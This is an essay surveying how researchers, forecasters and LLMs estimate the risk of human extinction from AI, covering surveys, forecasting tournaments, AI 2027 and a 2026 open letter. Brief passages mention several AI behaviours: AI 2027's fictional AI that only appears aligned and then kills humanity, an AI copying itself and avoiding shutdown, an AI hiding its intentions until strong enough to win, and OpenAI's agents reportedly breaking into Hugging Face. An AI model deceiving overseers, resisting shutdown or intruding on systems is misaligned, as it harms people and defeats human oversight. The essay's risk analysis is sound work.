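Most people who argue about extinction in public have unusually strong opinions, so they may not be typical of those who work on AI. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed the wider field four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the results of the best-known survey, from October 2023.

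The survey team tried to contact everyone who had published the year before at any of five leading conferences or in one leading journal. They emailed about 20,000 people, and 2,778 responded, or 15% of those with working addresses. The invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, so that people's views on extinction wouldn't affect whether they took part. Respondents received $50 for about 16 minutes' work. In an earlier trial, people offered the money had responded much more often than people offered nothing.

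### Four ways of asking about extinction

All respondents had to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100% probability among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Nearly all also answered a more direct question, which Grace and colleagues assigned at random from a set of three.

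| What respondents gave a probability for | Number answering | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| An extremely bad long-run effect, with extinction as the example | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| Future advances in AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| People's inability to control advanced AI causing that outcome | 661 | 10% | 51% |
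| Future advances in AI causing that outcome within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

Most of the researchers surveyed (68%) thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad one. The share who wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 70%. But 55% thought that other people's concerns about AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding the research, and more respondents preferred faster progress than slower progress. Respondents also worried about present harms, and 86% said that false information such as deepfakes deserved substantial or extreme concern.

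For the second wording in the table, the mean was 16.2%, more than three times the median. A few high answers can produce a gap like this. If nine researchers answered 0, 0, 1, 5, 5, 10, 15, 20 and 90%, the median would be the middle answer, 5%, and the mean would be 16.2% (146 divided by nine). Without the 90% answer, the mean would fall to 7% and the median would stay at 5%.

The median is the answer given by the researcher in the middle. The mean is a better estimate of the risk if you think each of the nine is equally likely to be right, because a one in nine chance that the risk is 90% adds 10 percentage points to the estimate. But one person who misread the question or typed a high number to make a point can also shift the mean a lot.

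The median answer also differed with the wording of the question. The third item in the table had twice the median of the second, though it can't be more likely, because losing control of AI is only one way for AI to cause extinction or disempowerment. Different people answered the two questions, and the groups weren't far apart, with 47% of one and 51% of the other giving at least 10%. Chance alone would produce a gap that size about one time in ten. The median doubled because so many people gave round answers of exactly 5% or 10% that a few could move it from one to the other.

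Answers about timing were more inconsistent. Respondents gave an even chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but put the same chance for every occupation at 2116, although an occupation is just a collection of tasks. Grace and colleagues also cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was put. Those who had seen the odds of some unlikely events gave much lower estimates. AI researchers are more used to probabilities, but their 5% might also have been lower if the survey had begun with a list of rare disasters.

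In another survey, in 2022, 36% of researchers who work on language found it plausible that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports on a 2019 survey that asked about long-run effects in much the same way as Grace's surveys. Respondents' median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was 2%.

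### Three years later

Some of the respondents' forecasts of what AI would be able to do have proved inaccurate. They expected AI to solve a long-standing unsolved problem in mathematics in the 2040s at the earliest, about 20 years after it could write a bestselling novel. OpenAI's model solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 2026. This is a reason to distrust their dates for human-level AI, and a weaker reason to distrust their estimates of the danger.

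Faster progress may not have made researchers more afraid. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and the year by which respondents gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. Over the same period, the share who gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome fell from 48% to 38%. The 2023 survey covered more outlets, but people who had published at the two original conferences answered much like the rest. It is therefore unclear whether the advances of 2026 have raised the median. Grace ran the survey again in 2024, and wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025 that the results were "coming soon".

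### Do the worried know more?

Grace's surveys mostly record what researchers believe. Field, who found the "controllable tool" and "uncontrollable agent" clusters, wanted to know why researchers disagree. Of the 111 people who answered Field's survey, about two-thirds were academics and a sixth worked in industry. Roughly ten were AI safety researchers, most of them from the Cambridge fellowship Field was working on.

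Field also asked how well people knew some terms from AI safety and from ordinary machine learning.

| Term | Meaning | Had never heard of it, or had only heard of it |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | How to make an AI reliably pursue human aims | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | Ways of supervising AIs that are more capable than their supervisors | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | Almost any goal gives an agent reason to seek survival and resources | 63% |
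| Coherent extrapolated volition | Yudkowsky's proposal that AI should do what people would want if they were wiser and better informed | 77% |
| Markov random fields | A standard statistical model, included for comparison | 41% |

Only 21% of respondents knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, although much of the case for extinction depends on it. Some may have known the idea but not the term, since 51% agreed that advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control.

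The people least familiar with AI safety terms worried least. Among those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others. But the link was sometimes weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that belief.

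Field suspects that many sceptics are less worried because they have never encountered the arguments they seem to reject. The causation could also run the other way, because people who are already worried have more reason to study the subject. Both could be true, and neither would show that the worriers are right. People who know the terms of astrology, for example, probably believe in it more than people who don't. Worriers wrote much of the literature that Field's terms come from, so anyone who knows it well has probably read more arguments from their side. The ten or so safety researchers could also account for a good part of the correlation, because they knew the terms and were much more worried than everyone else.

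An experiment can separate the two explanations better than a correlation can. Field randomly assigned each person one of four short passages. Three warned about AI or other powerful technologies, and the fourth was a magazine article that didn't mention extinction. If ignorance were the main reason people weren't worried, the warnings should have worried them more than the article did. Field found no significant difference. However, the reading took less than five minutes and only 87 people continued past it, so a modest effect would have been easy to miss.

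A longer encounter with the arguments did change some minds. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people who came to hear Soares at Harvard that March. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, then Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes. Of the 89 people who answered both before and after, 15 had previously heard only a little about the subject. Nine of those 15 raised their estimates of the risk and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

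This somewhat supports the first explanation, since newcomers became more worried after hearing the case for concern. But they may have been persuaded without becoming better informed, and hearing LeCun might have made them less worried. Beforehand, audience members who had read more about the subject were no more worried than the others. A better test would follow researchers through a course covering the strongest arguments on both sides.

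Field's clusters also leave out many respondents. Of those surveyed, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that those risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. Someone can consistently think a danger is exaggerated and still want engineers to work on it.

### A panel that could change its mind

Grace and Field surveyed people without showing them anyone else's answers. In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions over several rounds. Between rounds they read one another's anonymous answers and reasons, and can revise their own. This is meant to remove disagreements caused by misunderstanding without pressuring people to agree with someone famous.

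*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round survey of 272 experts in late 2025. The experts estimated the chance of catastrophe from each of 24 kinds of risk over the next five years. Assuming that companies and governments carried on as they were, they gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance. The highest estimate was 21.5%, for AIs with dangerous capabilities such as deception, designing weapons or spreading copies of themselves. The estimate for careless competition between developers was 16.6%. When the experts assumed instead that people took practical precautions, five risks stayed above 10% and none fell below 5%.

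These numbers look far more alarming than Grace's, but "catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, which is much milder than extinction. Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage in 2005. Someone could expect several catastrophes of this size and still think there is no chance of extinction.

The 18 risks also overlap a good deal, so their probabilities can't be combined as if they were independent. An AI that helps terrorists make a virus, for example, could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If each risk had an independent 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by late 2030 would be 1 − 0.9^18, or 85%, which few of the experts would probably accept. The figures are also averages, so a few high estimates may have pulled them up, as in the sample of nine.

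After three rounds, the experts still put substantial probability on both catastrophe and more limited harm. Saeri and colleagues interpret this as doubt about the size of the harm more than about whether it will happen. For dangerous capabilities, the margin of error around the average ran from 16.9% to 26.4%, and individual experts must have differed by more than that. The panel had particular trouble rating harm to AIs themselves, because the scale had no category for it and the experts had to adapt one written for human rights. Several said their ratings reflected confusion about the question, so on this topic discussion had failed to remove the kind of disagreement a Delphi study is supposed to remove.

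Many panellists are also named among the study's authors. People willing to rate two dozen AI risks three times probably take such risks more seriously than the average researcher does.

### Asking the machines

In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) put the second wording from Grace's survey to 241 LLMs from 33 developers. Each model answered five times at every reasoning setting it offers. The median estimate was 10%, and the middle 90% of models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The middle 90% of the 1,321 researchers who answered the same question in 2023 fell between 0% and 70%. The models gave loss of control over AI as the most likely cause in 88% of answers.

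The 241 answers are not independent expert opinions, because the models learned from overlapping collections of text, which probably include Grace's results and many articles about P(doom). About 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. Developers also train their models to give measured answers on controversial subjects. Similar training may therefore explain the close agreement, whether or not the answers are right.

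Statisticians have a formula for how much information is lost when errors go together:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of answers and ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two of them. If ρ were zero, 241 models would count as 241 independent opinions. They would count as about ten if ρ were 0.1, and as two if ρ were 0.5. Nobody can measure ρ without knowing the true probability, but it is probably high because the models share sources.

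A typical estimate rose from 7% among the cheapest models to 13.2% among the most expensive, which tend to be the most capable. This could mean that better models' estimates are more accurate, or that they reflect more of what worriers have written. Newer models didn't give higher estimates than older ones, which is slight evidence against the first explanation. Kauk suggests testing whether models still give similar estimates when developers exclude published ones from the training data. Until somebody does so, the main lesson may be that chatbot users could wrongly conclude that experts agree on 10%.

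### Who counts as an expert, and who doesn't answer

No profession has a record of predicting human extinction. AI researchers know the technology, but Grace and colleagues point out that they aren't experts in forecasting, and people chosen for their forecasting record have given much lower figures. Safety researchers know the arguments best, but most entered the field because they were worried. Attendees at Kestin and Soares's event answered nearly the same question as in Grace's survey, and their median before the talk was around 50%. Attendees were told to assume that companies would proceed largely unimpeded, but most of the difference from the 5% in Grace's survey probably comes from who chooses to attend a talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

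Seniority makes little difference to how AI researchers judge the risk. In the 2023 survey, 58% of all respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, as did 56% of those whose work had been cited more than 10,000 times. The figure was lower, at 48%, for people with at least twenty years in their field.

Non-response is a bigger problem. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reproduces a letter sent to a hundred of the most cited people in AI before Bostrom published *Superintelligence*. In it, Müller and Bostrom warned that the results would be representative only if nearly everybody replied. They asked for answers even from people who thought the exercise "futile or misguided", who had an obvious reason to ignore the letter.

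Grace and colleagues compared samples of researchers who took part in their 2023 survey with samples of those who didn't. Industry researchers were only 61% as common among participants as among non-participants, and people with more than a thousand citations were also less likely to respond. Zhang and colleagues had found the same pattern in 2019. Surveys therefore tend to under-represent well-known researchers and the company employees who build the most powerful systems. In Grace's data, the median answer was the same for academics and industry researchers, which suggests that the shortage of industry researchers had little effect on the results.

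It is harder to rule out that people's opinions about extinction kept them from responding. AI Impacts has a good answer to the suspicion that worried researchers inflated the result because they were more eager to take part. The median was also 5% among respondents who had thought little or not at all about the effects of machines smarter than people, compared with 9% among those who had thought about it a lot. But this doesn't account for sceptics who deleted the email. Grace knows of a few, and a tiny informal poll suggested they might be about a tenth of those who didn't respond, though Grace doubts there were that many.

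On the question that every respondent answered, 58% gave at least 5%. Only 15% of those contacted took part, so these people make up about 9% of everyone contacted (0.15 × 0.58). For the median of the whole group to be 5% or more, about 49% of non-respondents would also have to put the risk at least that high. The headline figure therefore holds if that share is slightly lower among non-respondents than among respondents, but not if it is ten points lower. If every non-respondent would have said zero, the median would be zero. Even then, more than 1,500 published AI researchers would have given at least a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody who understands AI takes the danger seriously.

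The median estimate may not be close to the true risk, although the median of many guesses can be very accurate. In 1906 the statistician Francis Galton collected 787 guesses at the weight of an ox at a country fair, and the median was within 1% of the right answer. But the people at the fair could see the ox, and many of them had experience of buying or butchering cattle. AI researchers have never seen a superintelligence, and they have read many of the same papers and heard many of the same arguments, so they may be wrong in the same direction. Surveying another ten thousand of them would make the median more precise, but not necessarily closer to the true risk.

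## What happened when sceptics and worriers made forecasts together

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to make and judge predictions, has brought together people who disagree about extinction and given them weeks or months to change one another's minds. Surveys like Grace's, by contrast, record what researchers think on their own. Much of the institute's work builds on research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose tournaments identified the first superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range predictions about world events.

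### The 2022 tournament

The institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, including specialists in AI, nuclear weapons and biological threats. They made forecasts alone and then in teams, and wrote down their reasons. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the hope was that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would lead them to agree on good estimates.

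Forecasting contests normally pay people for being right, which doesn't work when the question is whether everybody will be dead by 2100. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) had proposed also scoring people on how well they predicted other forecasters' answers. The institute used this method for questions about the years after 2030, and gave prizes for written arguments that helped others forecast better. Participants therefore had a financial reason to understand the other side and to persuade it. The method's weakness is that somebody who perfectly predicts a mistake shared by the other forecasters gets full marks.

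Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these median estimates:

| What AI might cause | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| The death of over a tenth of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |

Extinction here includes any outcome that leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive. The experts thought it was about eight times as likely this century as the superforecasters did, and months of argument hardly changed the gap. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants.

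Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say this would be puzzling if people had been weighing the evidence impartially, but less so if they were looking for support for what they already believed, knowing that events wouldn't soon prove them wrong. People who strongly believed AI was dangerous made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

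Participants also gave practical reasons. In the discussion of the institute's announcement, one said that comment threads were a poor way to discuss something so complicated. Another recalled waiting more than a week for feedback and having forgotten the question by the time it came. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. The experts were also an unusual group, since 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Some of the disagreement may therefore have come from differences in social circles as much as from differences between experts and forecasters.

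### How the short-range forecasts turned out

By 2025, events had settled 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Both groups had underestimated AI. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
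| Its score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts came closer on all four results. Their probabilities multiply to about 0.2% and the superforecasters' to about 0.003%, so if the results were independent, they would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1. But the results were probably all surprising because language models improved faster than either group expected. If they count as a single surprise, the average probabilities of 24.6% for the experts and 9.7% for the superforecasters favour the experts' view by only about 2.5 to 1.

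This doesn't show that the experts were right about extinction, because the two groups were about equally accurate across all the settled questions. Both expected too much of green hydrogen and of machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, and individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that assumed nothing would change. The most accurate forecasters were no more or less worried about long-run risks than the least accurate, so nobody can yet settle the argument by siding with the better forecasters. More questions come due in 2030, including one on whether Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%.

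### Eleven sceptics and eleven worriers

Scott Alexander suggested that the tournament had not produced agreement because many participants had barely encountered the arguments about extinction before, and had to consider them alongside a dozen other questions. The institute tested this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what would settle their dispute. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the results in 2024 in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

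The eleven sceptics had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament, and nine of them were superforecasters. The eleven worriers were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. Open Philanthropy, a foundation with close ties to effective altruism, paid for the study, and its staff recommended some of the worriers. The sceptics read a series of essays on why this may be humanity's most important century, and most of them attended question sessions with specialists in AI risk. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, in which the two had to summarise each other's views and then look for cruxes. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worrier 31.

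Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either extinction or a collapse that, for at least a million years, kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year. This definition is narrower than most worriers' own, since it excludes a future in which machines hold all the power and billions of people live on under them.

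| | Median before | Median after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Worriers | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The sceptics had little to do with the worriers' small shift. Six worriers lowered their estimates, and three of those six said this was because politicians and the public had begun to take the risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. The two groups remained far apart even on a question where a few survivors in remote places would make no difference. The worriers saw a 32% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity before 2100, and the sceptics saw a 1% chance.

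These results count against Field's suspicion that many sceptics are calm because they have never encountered the arguments. The typical sceptic in this study had spent the equivalent of two working weeks studying the arguments, and Rosenberg and colleagues found that each side could summarise the other's case well. However, the institute had picked people who already disagreed strongly, so the study provides less evidence about researchers who have not thought much about the matter.

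### Why the cruxes explained so little

Participants and organisers proposed about 250 cruxes, most of them questions that events would settle by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that knowing the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical worrier by roughly 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

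That sounds feeble, but there is a mathematical reason not to expect much more. Your estimate today should equal the average of the estimates you would hold after each possible answer, weighted by how likely you think each answer is. One of the study's examples is a worrier at 25% who sees a 20% chance of some reassuring result. The result would lower the estimate to 6.2%, and its absence would raise it to 29.7%:

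0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

The sceptic's estimates have to balance in the same way. If both people give the reassuring result the same 20% chance, neither can expect the answer to narrow the gap between them, because a wider gap after one answer would offset a narrower gap after the other. People can expect a question to bring their views closer only if they disagree about how likely each answer is. In the tournament, experts and superforecasters had often agreed about the next few years of AI while disagreeing about extinction.

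Different evidence would also change each side's mind. The worriers' best cruxes tended to be about alignment research. The sceptics weren't much moved by theory, and wanted to see whether AI would lead to lethal technologies or show a harmful drive for power in the real world. Near-term economic effects, which fill much of the public debate, weren't a strong crux for either side. One of the most informative questions for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds. OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face was at least partly the kind of demonstration the sceptics had asked for, so it would be worth asking the same 22 people the original question again.

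### Agreeing that powerful AI is coming

Sceptics and worriers gave almost the same chance, 90% and 88% respectively, that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically important mental work by 2100. If a catastrophe requires AI of that kind, the typical sceptic's forecasts imply that such AI has about a 0.13% chance of causing one this century (0.12% divided by 0.9). The typical worrier's forecasts imply about a 23% chance, which is roughly 170 times as high.

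The tournament's results were less lopsided. In a survey afterwards, the institute asked participants to assume that AGI, defined as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, had arrived by 2070. Hadshar compares their answers with their earlier ones, which didn't make that assumption.

| Chance of extinction | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2100, with no assumption about AGI | 0.225% | 2% |
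| By 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| By 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

The superforecasters' estimate more than quadrupled, so they had been less worried partly because they doubted that AGI would arrive soon. But the experts' estimate was still six times as high. Extending the forecasts by another century narrowed the gap to a factor of just over two.

The timeframe made an even bigger difference in the adversarial collaboration. The worriers gave a 40% chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human life miserable within the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30%. But the sceptics' median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the worriers' was 2045. Someone who expects humans to stay in control for four more centuries can agree with much of the worriers' case without thinking the risk is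 urgent.

Rosenberg and colleagues link much of the remaining disagreement to differences in general outlook. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and to distrust arguments with many steps. The worriers thought of the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived, and they were more willing to rely on theory. Neither starting point is unreasonable, and it is hard to think of anything that could happen by 2030 to refute either.

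### An evening at Harvard

Nate Soares's hour-long event at Harvard in March 2026 seems to have changed people's estimates of the risk more than eight weeks of adversarial collaboration did. Among the 89 people whom Kestin and Soares surveyed before and after the event, about half the audience, the median estimate rose from 50% to 70%. The median exaggerates the change because people chose from broad ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, so a few people switching ranges can move it by 20 points. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 didn't change their answer.

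The audience was self-selected and wasn't typical even of Harvard. Before Soares spoke, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. Soares also co-authored the study. People who had just listened to him may have felt some pressure to agree, though they answered anonymously.

The audience's views didn't converge over the evening, either. The newcomers had changed their views most, so by the end people who knew more about the subject were less worried than the rest, which they hadn't been at the start. A talk may work best on people who haven't taken a side, and the institute had filled its adversarial collaboration with people who had.

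### The continuing panel

Since 2025 the institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly collects forecasts from more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The experts include computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reported that experts and superforecasters differed on few questions, and that where they did, the experts expected faster progress.

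By spring 2026, the superforecasters had largely caught up with the experts on AGI timelines. Both groups gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Assuming this happens, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. To count as AGI, an AI had to outperform nine out of ten professionals at nearly all the desk work in every occupation, for no more than five times the cost. Both groups had also raised their estimates of how much AI will have changed society by 2040, and the superforecasters had raised theirs by about twice as much.

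Even so, the panel was still struggling to keep up with AI progress. In April it began forecasting how long a software task AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. The experts and superforecasters predicted about three and a half hours. Before the survey closed, METR had already measured just over three hours for one of Anthropic's models.

The next survey, in May and June, covered harm. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's estimate of the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years:

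| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the rapid-progress scenario, AI could match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks by 2030. Experts thought this would make such a catastrophe five times as likely this century, but the typical expert still gave it only a 10% chance. The AI experts in the 2022 tournament had said 12% by 2100 without assuming rapid progress. The newer panel is a different and broader group, so its lower figure doesn't show that experts have become less worried.

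The superforecasters were more pessimistic than the experts about smaller disasters. They gave a 70% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage, while the experts gave 62%.

### *AI 2027* and the forecasters who moved

The best-known forecast of recent years, *AI 2027*, is a story rather than a single number like the panel's forecasts. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote it with Eli Lifland, Scott Alexander and others at the AI Futures Project, and published it in April 2025. In the story, an American company automates its programming and then its research, and reaches superintelligence during 2027. In one ending, the company slows down and builds an AI that people can control. In the other, which Pinker quotes, it keeps racing against China with an AI that only appears to be aligned. The AI covers prairies and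 icecaps with factories, finds the remaining humans in the way, and in 2030 kills almost everybody with biological weapons and the survivors with drones.

The year in the title was the one the authors considered most likely, and their median dates were somewhat later. For example, if someone gives 2027 a 20% chance and each of the next eight years 10%, 2027 is the most likely year but the median is 2030.

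*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), published in February, compared the AI 2027 story with actual events. It found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the story's pace, a figure Lifland and Kokotajlo revised to about 75% in July. If progress continued at 65%, the leap to superintelligence, which happens within 2027 in the story, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Before allowing for AI's help with research, they expected it to take even longer, because computing power and research staff would grow more slowly.

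By November, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all its authors thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed AI development a great deal. Previously, even the author who expected it soonest had given only a 50% chance of it arriving before 2029. Their main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one company.

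Other forecasters moved in the same direction. In *‘I was seriously wrong’*, Croxton (2026) reports that some experts now think superintelligence could arrive as soon as 2027. Sentinel, a forecasting group that watches for global catastrophes, brought its date for superhuman AI forward from 2031 to about 2028. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with actual AI progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had done somewhat better, and company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic. Todd had also expected slower progress than occurred. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 top forecasters, human and AI, gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of mathematical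 problems that includes the Navier–Stokes problem, before the end of the year.

All these revisions are about when powerful AI will arrive. They can raise somebody's estimate of extinction by a given date without changing their view of the danger. A worrier might think superintelligence would have a 20% chance of killing everyone soon after it arrived. If they raise the chance of it arriving by 2030 from 25% to 75%, their estimate of extinction from that cause rises from 5% to 15%. For someone who puts the danger at 0.13%, the same change in timing raises the estimate from about 0.03% to 0.1%. Sceptics and worriers could therefore agree on the date and still disagree about how dangerous superintelligence would be. But earlier dates do give sceptics one new reason for concern, because they leave less time for safety research and for institutions to adapt.

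### Do odds of extinction mean anything?

Steven Pinker calls such estimates "moods with decimal points", and Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, calls P(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". She argues that the odds of dying in a plane crash come from a century of records, but AI has never wiped out humanity, so there are no cases to count. She cites Narayanan and Kapoor, who say forecasters have no special knowledge, evidence or models that would make their hunches about this risk better than anyone else's. She also thinks the median of many baseless numbers is itself baseless.

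Superforecasters earned their reputation on elections, wars and treaties, none of which had happened before in quite the same form, so a lack of past cases doesn't by itself make forecasting useless. People can trust such forecasts because checks have found that events given a 10% chance happen about a tenth of the time. But Harford (2026) points out in *The problem with P(doom)* that Tetlock's method of checking forecasts is to set a deadline and wait, which is of little use when the forecast is human extinction.

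Small probabilities are also very hard to check even when people survive. If a forecaster always said 0.1% when the right answer was 1%, there would still be about a 5% chance (0.99^300) that after 300 independent questions none of the events had happened and the mistake had gone unnoticed. A superforecaster's good record on ordinary questions is therefore weak evidence on whether 0.38% is a better estimate than 3%. The wording of a question can also outweigh every other influence on an estimate. The experiment in which college graduates' estimates differed by a factor of nearly a million was part of the institute's research for the tournament. One of the institute's staff thought that practised forecasters would be less affected, but other readers pointed out that nobody knew how much less.

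The usual defence is that decisions need some number. A government that refuses to estimate the risk still has to decide how much to spend on reducing it, and whatever it decides will make sense only if the risk is above or below a certain level. For example, suppose a research programme would cost $100 billion and cut the risk of extinction by a tenth. If each of eight billion lives is worth just $1 million, extinction would cost $8,000 trillion, and the programme is worthwhile if the risk is above:

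$100 billion / (0.1 × $8,000 trillion) = 0.0125%

The typical sceptic in the adversarial collaboration, at 0.12%, should pay for the programme just as readily as the typical worrier, at 20%. But suppose a worldwide halt to AI development would halve the risk and cost $100 trillion, a little less than the world produces in a year. The halt would then be worth its cost only if the risk were above 2.5%, so the worrier would support it and the sceptic would oppose it. A rough estimate of the risk is enough to decide on the programme, because the threshold is so low, but the decision on a halt depends on a disagreement that months of discussion failed to resolve.

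When the institute asked the tournament's forecasters how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent various existential risks, superforecasters and experts both gave AI the largest share. One sceptic in the adversarial collaboration wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

Harford replies that even an accurate number can leave out what matters. He recalls a mainframe manufacturer whose planners carefully forecast world demand for computing power but didn't think seriously about what form it would take, which turned out to include laptops and games consoles. Someone certain that the risk was 5% would still not know whether to worry about a rogue AI, an engineered virus or a gradual loss of control, each of which calls for different precautions.

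He is more interested in forecasts of smaller disasters, because people can check those. The Forecasting Research Institute began publishing some in September 2026. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) explains that LLMs make the forecasts and update them almost continuously. They cover disasters that kill anywhere from a thousand people to a tenth of humanity. Harford reports that the models' forecasts put the chance of AI causing a disaster of the largest size at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. If the forecasts of small disasters prove accurate, people will have somewhat more reason to trust those of large ones. This would work best for dangers that grow gradually, such as cyberattacks, and badly for the danger that most worries Yudkowsky and Soares, an AI that behaves well until it is strong enough to win, because few small disasters of that kind would come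 first.

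## The warnings of September 2026 and the argument over motives

Superforecasters and AI experts argued about extinction for months, and few people outside the field noticed. In September 2026, one researcher's resignation put the same dispute on television within two days. More of the reaction was about why people were giving such warnings than about whether the warnings were true.

### From the July letter to the November proposals

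On 28 July, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that AI's abilities could grow beyond anyone's control once AI research was automated, and that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing progress. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes these as tools for slowing down if that ever becomes necessary, so signing didn't commit anyone to a slowdown or to a particular P(doom). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan both signed. Both companies then endorsed the letter, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

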